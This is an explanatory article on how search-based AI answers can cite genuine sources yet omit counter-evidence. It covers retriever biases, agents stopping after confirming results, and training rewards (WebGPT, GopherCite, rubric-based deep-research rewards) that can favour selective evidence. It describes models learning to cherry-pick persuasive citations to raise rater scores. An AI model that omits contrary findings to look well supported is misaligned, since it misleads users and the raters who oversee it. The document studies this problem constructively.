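# Cherry-picked evidence and omitted counter-evidence in AI-generated answers

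## How an answer can cite true evidence and still mislead

Cherry-picking means presenting the evidence for a claim and leaving out the evidence against it. The word usually implies intent when applied to people, but an AI system that searches for sources and writes a cited answer can do the same thing unintentionally. Its answer can quote real sources accurately and still mislead the reader about what researchers have found. The system uses only part of the evidence on a subject, which it selects in several steps, and each step can bias the answer.

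### From a question to a cited answer

A language model on its own writes from what it learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) describes a design that adds a search step. A retriever gives each passage in a document collection a probability based on its relevance to the user's question, and keeps only the *K* highest. A language model, called the generator, then writes the answer. The probability of each word depends on the question, a retrieved passage and the words already written. A passage outside the top *K* cannot affect the answer, whatever it contains.

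Commercial products work in much the same way. *Search Engines in the AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for "answer engines", search products such as Perplexity that return a written summary. The software fetches likely sources, puts them into a prompt with the user's question, and instructs a language model to write a self-contained answer. Citations link the answer's statements to their sources.

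A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, opens documents over several rounds, decides when to stop and then writes a cited answer. Products often call this deep research. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) summarizes the loop as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses only three tools for this: a search that returns titles, addresses and short snippets, a fetch that returns the full text of a page, and a stop. What the agent reads early on affects what it looks for next. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that one supporting document near the start can lead the agent to write similar queries, find more supporting documents and stop before it finds any contrary evidence.

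### Twelve trials, three citations

Suppose someone asks whether a certain supplement lowers blood pressure. Researchers have run 12 trials, all equally good. Three support the claim. The other nine found no reduction, and they are precise enough to count against it: their margins of error exclude any effect large enough to matter to a patient. (A small, noisy trial that merely fails to find an effect would tell us little either way.)

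The 12 trials form the evidence pool, a set of documents fixed in advance against which we judge an answer's choice of evidence. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis* instead uses "evidence pool" for the documents an agent has itself gathered. Under that definition, an agent that gathered only the three favourable trials would match its own pool perfectly. The other nine trials are counter-evidence, findings in the pool that count against the answer's claim. The weight of evidence, meaning where the findings point given the number, size and quality of the studies, is against the supplement.

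Suppose an AI system answers that the supplement lowers blood pressure and cites the three favourable trials. Someone then runs a support check, which tests whether a cited passage backs the statement it is attached to. All three citations pass, because each paper reports the reduction. Yet the reader comes away believing roughly the opposite of what the 12 trials together indicate. This is a one-sided answer, meaning one that presents evidence for one position although the pool holds substantial evidence for another. Its coverage, the share of the pool's relevant findings that it reports, is a quarter. Its balance, how closely its mix of evidence matches the pool's, is poor.

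In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) presented GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs its answers with word-for-word quotations. They warned that verified quotes do not rule out cherry-picking, since a study can look convincing to anyone unaware that several others failed to replicate it. Human raters could miss such a case because their instructions only required the evidence to convince them that the whole answer was true, and required them to reject an answer they happened to know was false. A rater who had read the nine trials would therefore have rejected the supplement answer, but other raters would have had no reason to. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that checking a claim only against its cited source confuses support from a text with support from scientific consensus.

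### Where the nine trials can go missing

The nine trials can drop out at four points, and the finished answer may look the same whichever it was.

The agent may never have searched for contrary papers. A query worded around the supplement's benefits is more likely to return papers that agree, and an agent that has found three may stop there. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, produced a similar loss of counter-evidence in an experiment. They gave AI models questions about fictional worlds, and in some runs the user began by suggesting a wrong answer. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of runs in which the search results included any counter-evidence fell by 55.5 percentage points when the user made that suggestion.

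The query may instead have been neutral, but the retriever ranked the nine trials too low. If they rank 11th to 19th and the cut-off is ten, the generator never receives them. This is hard to distinguish from a badly chosen query by looking at the results alone; one has to rerun the search with better wording and see whether the trials appear. Search agents can miss evidence at a further step, because they see titles and snippets and open only some of the pages. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted a wrong hint and then examined the runs that ended in the hinted answer. Of ten such runs by the model Qwen3.5, eight had retrieved the page with the correct answer, but only three had opened it. None of the 21 such runs by another model, Nemotron, had retrieved the page. These numbers are small, but the difference between the two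 models is clear.

The generator may also have had all 12 trials but written about only three. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) calls this "Evidence Omission" and illustrates it with a question about enriched living conditions and brain inflammation in mice. An agent's working notes reported relevant findings from a review and a primary study. The researchers deleted those findings and left a remark that the search had mostly returned work on ordinary ageing, and the altered notes still read plausibly. In the products that Venkit and colleagues examined, answers displayed 4.31 sources on average and cited 3.0. This difference shows that selection continues after retrieval, but it is a poor measure of lost counter-evidence because some of the listed sources duplicated one another.

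Finally, the contrary finding may be in the same paper that the answer cites. One of the three favourable trials might discuss the nine others in its closing pages, while the answer reports only the headline result. Venkit and colleagues had 21 experts try three answer engines, and 19 of them complained that the engines used the retrieved sources selectively. One said that a source "actually has both pros and cons" but the system had picked only the arguments it required. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of answers about scholarly papers, lists ignored sections and missed main points among the omissions that experts found. The experts worried that people who had not read the paper closely would never know about the omissions.

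The right fix depends on which step fails. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, the wrong suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points, and the model's searches returned much less counter-evidence. GLM-5's accuracy fell by 21.2 points even though counter-evidence appeared in its search results as often as before. GLM-5's failure came later, when it opened documents or used them, so better queries would probably not have fixed it.

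### Which omissions do harm

Every answer leaves something out. A reply to a one-line question doesn't need the dosing schedules and funding sources of 12 trials. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) likewise accept in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that a concise AI-written medical note can legitimately drop facts that came up in the consultation. An omission is harmful if restoring the missing material would change what a careful reader concludes. A careful reader is someone who reads attentively and believes what the answer gives reason to believe, but who need not know the field.

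We have to apply the test to the missing findings together. Restore one of the nine trials and the reader sees three results for the claim and one against, and may well keep the same opinion. Taken one at a time, then, all nine omissions could pass as harmless. Restore all nine and the conclusion changes. Nor is it a matter of counting links: an answer that reported three positive and nine negative trials, and linked to only four of the papers, would mislead nobody. (Showing three trials on each side as though the evidence were even would be the opposite error, false balance.)

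*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for news. It compares an interpretation of a story based on the headline and picture alone with one based on the full article. The preview counts as misleading if it gives a substantially different impression of the event or its implications. Language models produced the interpretations and labels for 6,000 previews, and human annotators found the labels more than 94% accurate. However, the team had kept only the cases on which two models agreed, so that figure leaves out the doubtful ones.

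Doubtful cases are fairly common. When Fox and colleagues had two frontier models grade the importance of the same clinical details without guidance, the models' agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.177 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, kappa reached 0.662, but the pair of models and the set of details also differed, so the rubric may not account for all of the increase. The supplement example avoids this difficulty because its trials are equally good. That is seldom true of real questions, so somebody has to decide what would change a careful reader's mind before counting omissions.

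### Two other faults in citations

Much of the worry about AI citations concerns references that do not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and gives what it calls a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and agents, all since superseded, and found that 3% to 13% of the links had probably never existed. The fix is mostly mechanical. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker, fewer than 1% of their links were dead.

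A citation can also lead to a real paper that does not back the statement. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on unsolved biomedical questions, examined 4,649 citations to papers that exist. The cited paper fully supported the statement in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. In the remaining 15.9% it was the wrong paper, although a second AI grader put that share at 10.6%. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) similarly found that 14 models consistently gave working links to relevant pages but did worst on factual accuracy. Somebody has to read the cited page to catch this fault.

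The three citations in the supplement answer would pass both checks, because their links work and the papers report what the answer attributes to them. A reader can find the fault only by looking at papers the answer doesn't mention.

### What each kind of study can establish

Xiao, Wang and their colleagues study a statistical correction that uses the documents an agent opened to estimate the average direction of evidence in the whole pool. They prove that a correction which recovers the same average under every search method cannot also measure how much the method changed what the agent read. Even if two searches open papers on opposite sides of a question, their corrected estimates agree on average by design, so comparing the estimates can't show how much the agents' reading differed. The proof assumes, among other things, that every document had some chance of being selected, and it doesn't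 provide a failure rate for any product.

Controlled experiments can establish causes because they change one part of a system and hold the rest fixed. Xiao and Yu built 1,000 worlds out of fictional names, so that models could not rely on memory, and labelled every document by the answer it supported. This control made the test less realistic. Each world held 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long, and a fall of 55 points in such a world does not predict how large the fall would be on a medical question.

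Audits put realistic questions to systems that people use. They can show that a failure occurs, and how often, for the questions and product versions tested. They are less able to show where the evidence was lost, because outsiders rarely see the full rankings or the text that reached the generator. An audit also needs a standard for what the answer should have contained, and a reliable one is hard to establish. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. Alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After four rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI verifiers, they reached 90.9%.

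Studies of judges test the people or models that rate answers when a system is being trained or tested. Researchers plant a known omission and see whether the judge notices. Fox and colleagues did this with 500 pairs of medical notes, each pair differing by a single error. AI judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at identifying the flawed note when the error was an added or altered fact, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing, where 0.5 is chance. Results like these help show how far to trust a check, but they don't measure how often omissions occur in practice. The judges also had the transcript of the whole consultation to compare against, whereas anyone checking the supplement answer would first have to find the nine trials.

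## Why rewarding well-supported answers can reward selective evidence

Developers use ratings of answers to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, an evaluator (a person or another model) scores them, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Training will not discourage the model from leaving out counter-evidence unless doing so lowers the score, and it will make such omissions more common if they raise the score.

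### What the score depends on

An evaluator who reads only the answer scores it on its claim and the passages it shows, so evidence that the answer leaves out can't affect the score. If researchers have run three trials of a blood pressure supplement and all three found a reduction, an answer that cites them and says "the supplement lowers blood pressure" is a fair report. If researchers have run 12 trials and the other nine found no reduction, the same answer with the same three citations is misleading, but it gets the same score.

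A score that doesn't distinguish selective answers from complete ones doesn't necessarily reward omission. Training favours leaving out failed trials only if doing so raises the score. It will if the evaluator scores how strongly the cited passages support the claim, because citing a failed trial makes the claim look weaker. Even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone, some of its sampled answers will happen to leave out the failed trials, those answers will score higher, and training will produce more like them.

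However, the model also chooses which claim to make, which weakens the argument. An answer that the supplement probably does not work, citing nine failed trials, might score just as well, and so might an answer that three of 12 trials found a reduction. The reward favours whichever claim can be made to look most convincing, which may be a true one. This becomes dangerous when raters prefer a firm answer to an accurate but tentative one, or when the question already assumes the claim. Mixed evidence is probably the worst case, because the evidence for either side, presented alone, seems to support a firmer conclusion than all the evidence does.

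A minority of raters who know the field could also remove the incentive to omit counter-evidence, if they penalized omissions heavily enough. As an invented example, suppose the one-sided answer scores 0.9 with raters who have never heard of the nine trials and 0.2 with raters who have, while an accurate answer scores 0.8 with both. If a share *q* of raters know about the trials, the one-sided answer averages 0.9 − 0.7*q*, which beats 0.8 only when *q* is below 1/7, or about 14%. If informed raters gave the one-sided answer zero, the threshold would fall to 1/9, or about 11%.

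### Three favourable results out of 60

Three genuine citations look like good evidence, and whether they are depends on how many tests there were. Suppose an effect does not exist, and each of 60 independent tests has a 5% chance of favouring it anyway. The chance of at least three favourable results is one minus the chances of getting none, one or two:

1 − (0.95⁶⁰ + 60 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹ + 1,770 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵⁸) = 1 − (0.046 + 0.145 + 0.226) ≈ 0.58

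(There are 1,770 ways to pick two tests out of 60.) So more often than not, a system that searches this literature could find three real studies supporting an effect that doesn't exist.

How much three citations should persuade a reader also depends on how often tests detect a real effect. The table below assumes that they detect it 80% of the time, and that the answer cites three favourable results whenever three exist.

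| Tests run | Chance of at least three favourable results if there is no effect | The same chance if the effect is real | How strongly three citations favour the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0125% | 51% | 4,096 to 1 |
| 12 | 2% | over 99.9% | 51 to 1 |
| 60 | 58% | over 99.9% | 1.7 to 1 |

A reader who starts out 50% confident that the effect is real should become almost certain of it in the first row, but only 63% confident in the last. The citations are the same in every row, so the reader can't tell which row applies without knowing how many tests were run.

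The supplement falls in the second row. Three favourable results out of 12 would be unusual if it had no effect, but nine failures out of 12 would be far more unusual if it worked. On the same assumptions, all 12 results together favour "no effect" by about 300 to 1. Someone who took the three favourable trials for the whole record would instead conclude that the evidence favours the supplement working by 4,096 to 1.

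The 58% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. Under the usual two-sided 5% threshold, half of the false alarms are unfavourable, so each study has a 2.5% chance of a favourable one, and the chance of three or more drops to about 19%. The calculation also assumes that studies are independent, but real ones aren't, because teams copy one another's methods and mistakes.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

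Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, who first trained models to cite web pages, saw this problem. In *WebGPT* (2021), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and quote passages that supported its answers. The quotes were largely there to help raters, because technical claims are hard to judge from scratch and raters agree more often when they only have to compare a claim with a quoted source. The team therefore asked raters whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, and did not require them to do independent research.

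Raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. Their instructions put unsupported information first, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, then any additional helpful information. An answer could earn credit under the third criterion for citing a contrary study, but omitting the study would not count against it unless the rater noticed. Seeing answers in pairs may have helped a little, since one answer might cite a study that the other had left out. A reward model learned to predict the raters' preferences. The largest system then wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred these answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time.

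Nakano and colleagues conceded that their procedure encourages models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", whether or not those references reflect the evidence fairly. They expected more capable models and more subjective questions to make this worse. They reported early signs of the problem in WebGPT, which tended to accept the assumptions built into a question.

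Those signs are weak evidence. The team wrote 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, in sceptical, neutral and affirming versions. Affirming questions seemed to draw more inaccurate answers, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The wording had no clear effect on whether an answer endorsed the belief, and the team did not check which references the model had passed over. The team suggested debate as a remedy, in which developers train models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

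Menick and colleagues asked raters whether each GopherCite answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it. Their reward model received only the quotation GopherCite had chosen, so that it scored answers from the same material a user would have. The rest of the source documents could not affect the reward, even though the software had already fetched them. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers raised the share that raters found plausible and supported from 50.4% to 80.0% on one set of factual questions. This was a real gain in what raters could see, but the same step would also pick a persuasive quotation over a more representative one if the persuasive one scored higher.

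On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract false answers, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. This gap is not a measure of cherry-picking, since in some failures the model took a slogan or a novel literally, as when it answered that Red Bull gives you wings. But Menick and colleagues partly blame the format. If no web page states that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, a true answer has nothing to quote. Negative findings can have the same problem. GopherCite could give only one quotation, so it could have conveyed the record of three trials against nine only if some page had already added it up.

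Menick and colleagues also warned that an answer might present one view as true where society has no consensus. Like the WebGPT team, they suggested using an adversary to look for evidence against the claim.

### Citation rewards since 2025

Both systems are now old, and newer training methods score answers on more than how well they are supported. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a deep research model with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria specific to each question. A judge model marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and training maximizes the expected total. The rubric can include findings that the answer should report, so omitting one can lower the score.

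*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives an exact formula for the reward:

*R* = 0.5 *R*(rubric) + 0.2 *R*(format) + 0.2 *R*(citations) + 0.1 *R*(search)

The citation term scores the quality of the citations for each claim and is based only on the sources that the answer cites, so the one-sided supplement answer could get full marks on it. The format term would not penalize the omission, and the search term encourages the model to use its search tools enough, but not to report what they return. If the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and one requires the failed trials, omitting them lowers the score by 0.05 out of a possible 1, and if no criterion mentions them, the omission has no effect on the score.

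*DEEPRUBRIC* uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples several reports on the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If two reports differ only in that one mentions the failed trials, and no criterion covers them, both get the same score and training does not favor the fuller one.

A good rubric can therefore remove the incentive, but only if its author knew about the counter-evidence. *DEEPRUBRIC*, as its full title indicates, draws its criteria from an "evidence tree". If that tree omits the nine trials, the rubric will too, and the problem moves from the model's search to the search used to build the rubric.

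"Comprehensive" can also mean supporting every step towards an answer, which is narrower than covering both sides. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks an artificial multi-step question into small factual statements. The agent earns reward for identifying the hidden people or things in each statement, citing pages that support it, and linking the statements to the final answer. This penalizes gaps in the reasoning, but the statements all lead to an answer the developers already know, so they don't include findings against it.

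### When a sceptical reader can force full disclosure

Economists have long studied a similar situation, in which a seller cannot lie but can withhold information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty. Since buyers always assume the worst that the statement allows, the seller does best by giving the true number, a result economists call unravelling.

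Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer assumes the missing data are very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. In another version of the model, the interested party reports the most favourable information and withholds the rest.

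Unravelling fails when the receiver doesn't know what evidence the sender holds. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, credits this result to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988). In their models, the sender has one piece of evidence with some probability, and otherwise none. Senders show good evidence and withhold bad evidence, so the receiver can't tell whether a silent sender has bad evidence or none.

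Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from zero to 100, and there is a 50% chance that the seller has counted them. A seller who has counted will reveal the number only if it is higher than what buyers would guess if the seller said nothing. That guess, *t*, must equal the average contents of all the boxes whose sellers stay silent, which are the uncounted boxes (averaging 50) and the counted boxes below *t* (averaging *t*/2). Solving for *t* gives about 41, so a seller who has counted 30 apples says nothing and buyers pay for 41. If 90% of sellers count, *t* falls to about 24. It reaches zero, and everyone discloses, only when buyers are certain that the seller has counted.

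Gao extends the analysis to large datasets and points out that verifying that data are real is easier than verifying that they are complete. A sender with plenty of unfavourable data can drop observations until the rest looks like the complete dataset of a sender with a better case. The selected data can still include failures, since even an effective drug fails in some trials. A summary that reports four successes and one failure may therefore be as selective as one that reports only successes. This practice harms honest senders with small but favourable datasets, who meet suspicion even though they disclose everything. It benefits selective senders more when the receiver is less sure how much data they started with.

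Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, let the sender run further experiments in private after a public one. They find that hidden experiments cause problems only if the receiver does not know how many the sender could have run. If the receiver knows that the limit is five, the sender can show five results, even uninformative ones, to prove that none are hidden.

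### A model and its rater

This partly carries over to AI answers. The assumption that the sender cannot lie roughly holds, because a rater can verify quotations. But the rater usually doesn't know how many relevant studies exist or how many the agent opened, so Dye's model fits better than Grossman's. A penalty for omitting trials will therefore also fall on an agent that never found them. That would be unfair in a market but may be useful in training, because the agent should have searched harder.

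A complete log of the agent's searches and opened pages would give the rater something like the known limit in Dai and colleagues' model. The rater could see if the agent had read the failed trials and ignored them. The log would help less if the agent had never searched for those trials, because it records only what the agent did.

The comparison is weakest on the receiver's side. Buyers in Grossman's model treat silence as bad news, but WebGPT's raters were instructed to judge claims by the references in front of them. A rater who follows these instructions comes close to what Dai and colleagues call "naive belief", which is what a receiver would conclude by assuming the sender had disclosed everything. Unravelling never starts with such raters, even if they know how many trials there were. They would need instructions to mark an answer down for missing evidence, and a way to find out what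 is missing.

The sender differs too. In the economists' models, the sender always wants to move the receiver's belief in the same direction, as a drug company wants people to think its drug works. A language model in training has no such fixed side, because a high score for the opposite claim is rewarded equally. The equilibria in the economists' models are therefore not direct predictions about AI systems.

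### Omission without an incentive

The arithmetic above also doesn't show what share of real answers leave out important counter-evidence. Only experiments that train models against raters can show how strongly models respond to the incentive to omit it. Raters may know more than we assumed here, and a model may keep habits of balanced writing from the text it was first trained on.

An omission also does not prove that an incentive caused it. A retriever can rank the nine trials below its cut-off even if nobody trained the system on ratings. Xiao and Yu's experiment with misleading suggestions cannot show what caused a model's tendency toward one-sided searching, because the model had already been through its developer's training.

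Researchers could separate the effects of the reward and the search by training two copies of the same model on the same questions, with rubrics that differ only in whether they require counter-evidence. They could then compare the copies' coverage of a fixed pool of evidence on new questions. If both copies left out the same findings, changing the reward would not fix the problem, and researchers would need to examine the search instead.

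## Experiments on retrieval: why ranking by relevance can favour agreeing text

Researchers can find out what might make a retriever rank counter-evidence below its cut-off by comparing the scores it gives to passages that differ in one respect.

### How a dense retriever ranks passages

Many systems now use a dense retriever, which is meant to compare texts by meaning rather than by shared words. It is a language model that converts a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers usually train it on questions paired with relevant passages, so that a passage's vector ends up close to those of the questions it answers. The software converts every passage in the collection in advance. When a query arrives, it converts the query too, then scores each passage *p* against the query *q* by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results:

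score(*q*, *p*) = *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ

The software keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores. The older method, keyword search, scores passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Its standard formula is BM25. Some systems combine the two methods.

Neither formula has a term for whether a passage agrees with the query or for what the other passages report, so any bias towards agreeing text must arise indirectly. A ranking favours agreeing text if, over many neutral questions, supporting passages make up a larger share of the top *k* than of the collection. Suppose someone asks a neutral question about the supplement and the retriever keeps four of the 12 trials. If the ranking is unrelated to the trials' results, those four will include one favourable trial on average, and all three favourable trials only about 2% of the time.

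### Ways the top results can become one-sided

A query may assume an answer. Stafford, in *Confirmation bias in search*, points out that a search for "health benefits of coriander" shares more words with pages that contain the phrase "health benefits" than with pages that don't. Similarly, a search for "supplement lowers blood pressure" matches a paper with that title more closely than one called "Effects of supplementation on haemodynamic outcomes".

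Contrary findings may also use different vocabulary. Papers that find no effect often report "no significant difference between groups", and some contradictions contain no negative word. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that expression of ALDH1, an enzyme, is associated with better outcomes in breast cancer. The paper that contradicts it reports that ALDH1 "correlated with poor prognosis". The two descriptions of the outcome share no words, so a keyword search has to rely on the names of the enzyme and the disease.

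Copies can crowd out other results. Suppose each of the three favourable trials led to a press release and three news stories with much the same wording, while the failed trials got no publicity. The collection now holds 15 pages about the successes and nine about the failures. Nearly identical pages get nearly identical scores, so if one of them ranks in the top ten, its copies probably will too, and pages about just two trials could fill the whole list.

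Finally, the collection may be lopsided, because researchers and journals publish positive results more often than null ones. If all three favourable trials appeared in print but only three of the nine failures did, a perfectly representative search would return an even split, and no change to the ranking could correct that.

### Tests of retriever shortcuts

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) looked for features that raise a document's score without making it a better answer. They turned facts that annotators had marked in Wikipedia articles into questions such as "Where was James Paul Maher born?", then built pairs of documents for 250 questions per test. In most tests, both documents contained the answer and differed in one respect.

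The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that used the same form of a name as the question, put the answer at the start rather than the end, or left out the text surrounding the answer. Repeating the subject's name also raised scores, but by less. For the form of the name, the retriever Dragon+ had a paired *t*-statistic of 16.62, where anything above 1.97 is statistically significant. With 250 pairs, the average difference in score was therefore about 1.05 standard deviations of the differences (16.62/√250).

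Short documents probably do well because the retriever compresses each document into one vector. Suppose, for simplicity, that this vector is the average of ten sentence vectors. If the relevant sentence would score 0.8 alone and the other nine 0.1 each, the document scores (0.8 + 9 × 0.1)/10 = 0.17.

The hardest test combined several shortcuts. One document gave the subject's name twice, followed by a sentence that mentioned the subject but not the answer. The other had the answer in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated article. In one pair, for example, the publisher of a video game appeared in the middle of an article about a Nigerian town. Eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs. This shows that shortcuts can outweigh the presence of an answer, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary searches fail, because they rarely involve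 such odd documents.

The preference for literal matches is probably the bias that matters most for counter-evidence. If the query repeats the words of a claim and the contrary papers use other words, those papers rank lower. This is an inference, since Fayyaz and colleagues varied the names of people and things rather than the wording of findings. Position matters when a contrary finding comes late in a document, as when a paper discusses earlier failures in its closing pages. Position should matter less in systems that split papers into short passages and score each one separately.

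The preference for short documents would help a one-line denial as much as a one-line claim of benefit when either competes with a long, qualified paper. The preference for repeated names favours neither side, because the supplement's name appears about as often in reports of failed trials as in reports of successful ones. That test covered repetition within a single document, not across near-duplicate pages. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) lists a preference for formal prose among other known shortcuts, and this might even help null results in journals compete with advertising.

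None of these tests involved a passage that denied a claim. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) came closer in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, which tested whether retrievers favour passages containing the answer to which their underlying language model already gives a higher probability. They generated pairs of sentences that stated the same kind of fact about the same subject but gave different answers. For each pair, they measured the difference in the probabilities the model gave the two answers without either sentence in its input, and compared it with the difference in the sentences' retrieval scores.

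Across eight retrievers, with 1,000 pairs each, the correlation ranged from 0.21 to 0.52, so the model's prediction accounted for 4% to 27% of the variation in score differences. The correlation was weaker, at 0.13 to 0.30, when the predicted answer appeared in a sentence about the wrong kind of fact, though ideally there would be no correlation in that case. In a separate test on questions with several correct answers, the retrievers still favoured the answers their models predicted.

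If the same holds for research findings, a retriever built on a model that has learned the supplement's good reputation would rank papers that support that reputation higher. But this bias favours the familiar answer, which may not be the user's. For a popular myth that scientists have often debunked, the familiar answer may be the debunking. Avigad and colleagues also used single template sentences and kept only pairs in which the model favoured the standard answer, so the size of the effect in ordinary searches is unknown.

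### Why denials often rank well

A passage that denies a claim is usually about the same thing as the claim. "The supplement lowers blood pressure" and "The supplement does not lower blood pressure" share most of their words, and a retriever of either kind will probably score them similarly. A retriever that can't distinguish denial from agreement can't systematically exclude denials. It will return them mixed with the supporting passages, and a later step has to separate the two.

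Sahoo and colleagues at GE HealthCare argue that this blurring makes dense retrieval bad at finding contradictions. They had five systems search a collection of 5,183 abstracts for evidence on 188 scientific claims, 124 with supporting abstracts and 64 with contradicting ones. They scored the systems by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a system 1 for a claim if the first correct abstract is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second and so on, then averages over the claims.

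| System | Finding support | Finding contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Keyword and dense search combined | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Dense search with 25 negatively worded queries and a scoring formula | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Dense search with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Keyword search with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

The team bases its argument on the third row, but the other rows don't fit it. Plain keyword search also did badly on contradictions, and dense search did slightly better than keyword search once both used a filter that kept only sentences with phrases such as "no evidence of". Elsewhere in the paper, the team attributes the 0.023 to the scoring formula.

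The team also compared two versions of the system that used the same keyword search and filter, changing only whether the classifier read whole abstracts or single sentences. The contradiction score rose from 0.156 to 0.750. Most of the contradicting abstracts must therefore have been among the 1,000 the search returned, but the system had failed to recognize them. Finding them was not hard, because 1,000 abstracts were almost a fifth of the collection. The paper is a preprint whose reference list is still placeholders. Its results are better evidence that systems mislabel contradictions than that dense retrievers exclude them.

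### Searching PubMed for papers that disagree

A larger test comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations that compares search systems on shared tasks. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that explicitly required counter-evidence. Teams received 194 sentences from answers to 40 health questions, along with some papers that supported them. For each sentence, they had to search 26.8 million PubMed abstracts and return up to three new papers that supported it and up to three that contradicted it. The organisers considered contradictions more important and required teams to list them first.

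Seven teams submitted 24 runs, each a complete set of results from one system. A language model judged the papers, and the organizers calculated an F1 score from 0 to 100, which combines the share of a run's papers that were right with the share of the right papers it found. The best F1 was 67.74 for support and 15.67 for contradiction. The run with the best support score got only 4.57 for contradiction, and three runs got zero.

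Experts also judged 244 abstracts for ten of the questions, using one run from each team and the organizers' baseline. If partial support counts, the best runs were correct for 68.33% of the papers they offered as support. No run was correct for more than 8.33% of the papers it offered as contradictions, a figure the baseline reached with a keyword search and a classifier trained on medical text.

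This gap doesn't measure how strongly search favours agreement, because teams had to classify papers as well as find them, and either step could have caused it. There may also have been few contradicting papers to find, because the sentences came from expert-curated answers and most may have been true. Gupta and colleagues' recall measure for the experts' judgements gives a sentence zero if no judged paper contradicts it, so if only one sentence in ten had such a paper, a perfect system would score 10%. The best run scored 10%, but they don't report how many of the 244 abstracts contradicted a sentence, so the run could have missed nearly all the contradicting papers or none of them.

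One team, uniud, submitted both keyword and dense runs. Without a second ranking step, its keyword run scored 39.10 for support and 1.87 for contradiction, while its dense run scored 19.82 and 5.07. The dense retriever found much less support and slightly more contradiction. We would expect the opposite if dense retrieval excluded disagreement.

The same team entered a second task, in which systems wrote cited answers. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote from dense results, 9.83% of its citations contradicted the sentence they accompanied, compared with 0.29% when it wrote from keyword results. The dense version had the higher rate in four of the team's five comparisons. The generator had evidently received contrary papers and cited them as though they agreed. However, the dense versions also had fewer supporting citations, so part of the difference may be because the dense retriever was worse in general.

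GE HealthCare's entry in this second task had no contradicting citations, which Sahoo and colleagues present as a strength. But they had run out of time to add their search for contradictions, so the generator received only papers the system had selected as support. An answer can therefore get a perfect score on this measure even if it is one-sided.

### How the wording of the query changes the evidence

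The evidence about queries is clearer. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote search terms to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms were slanted in one direction, and the slant correlated weakly with the person's prior belief (0.13 to 0.24). When people instead chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed.

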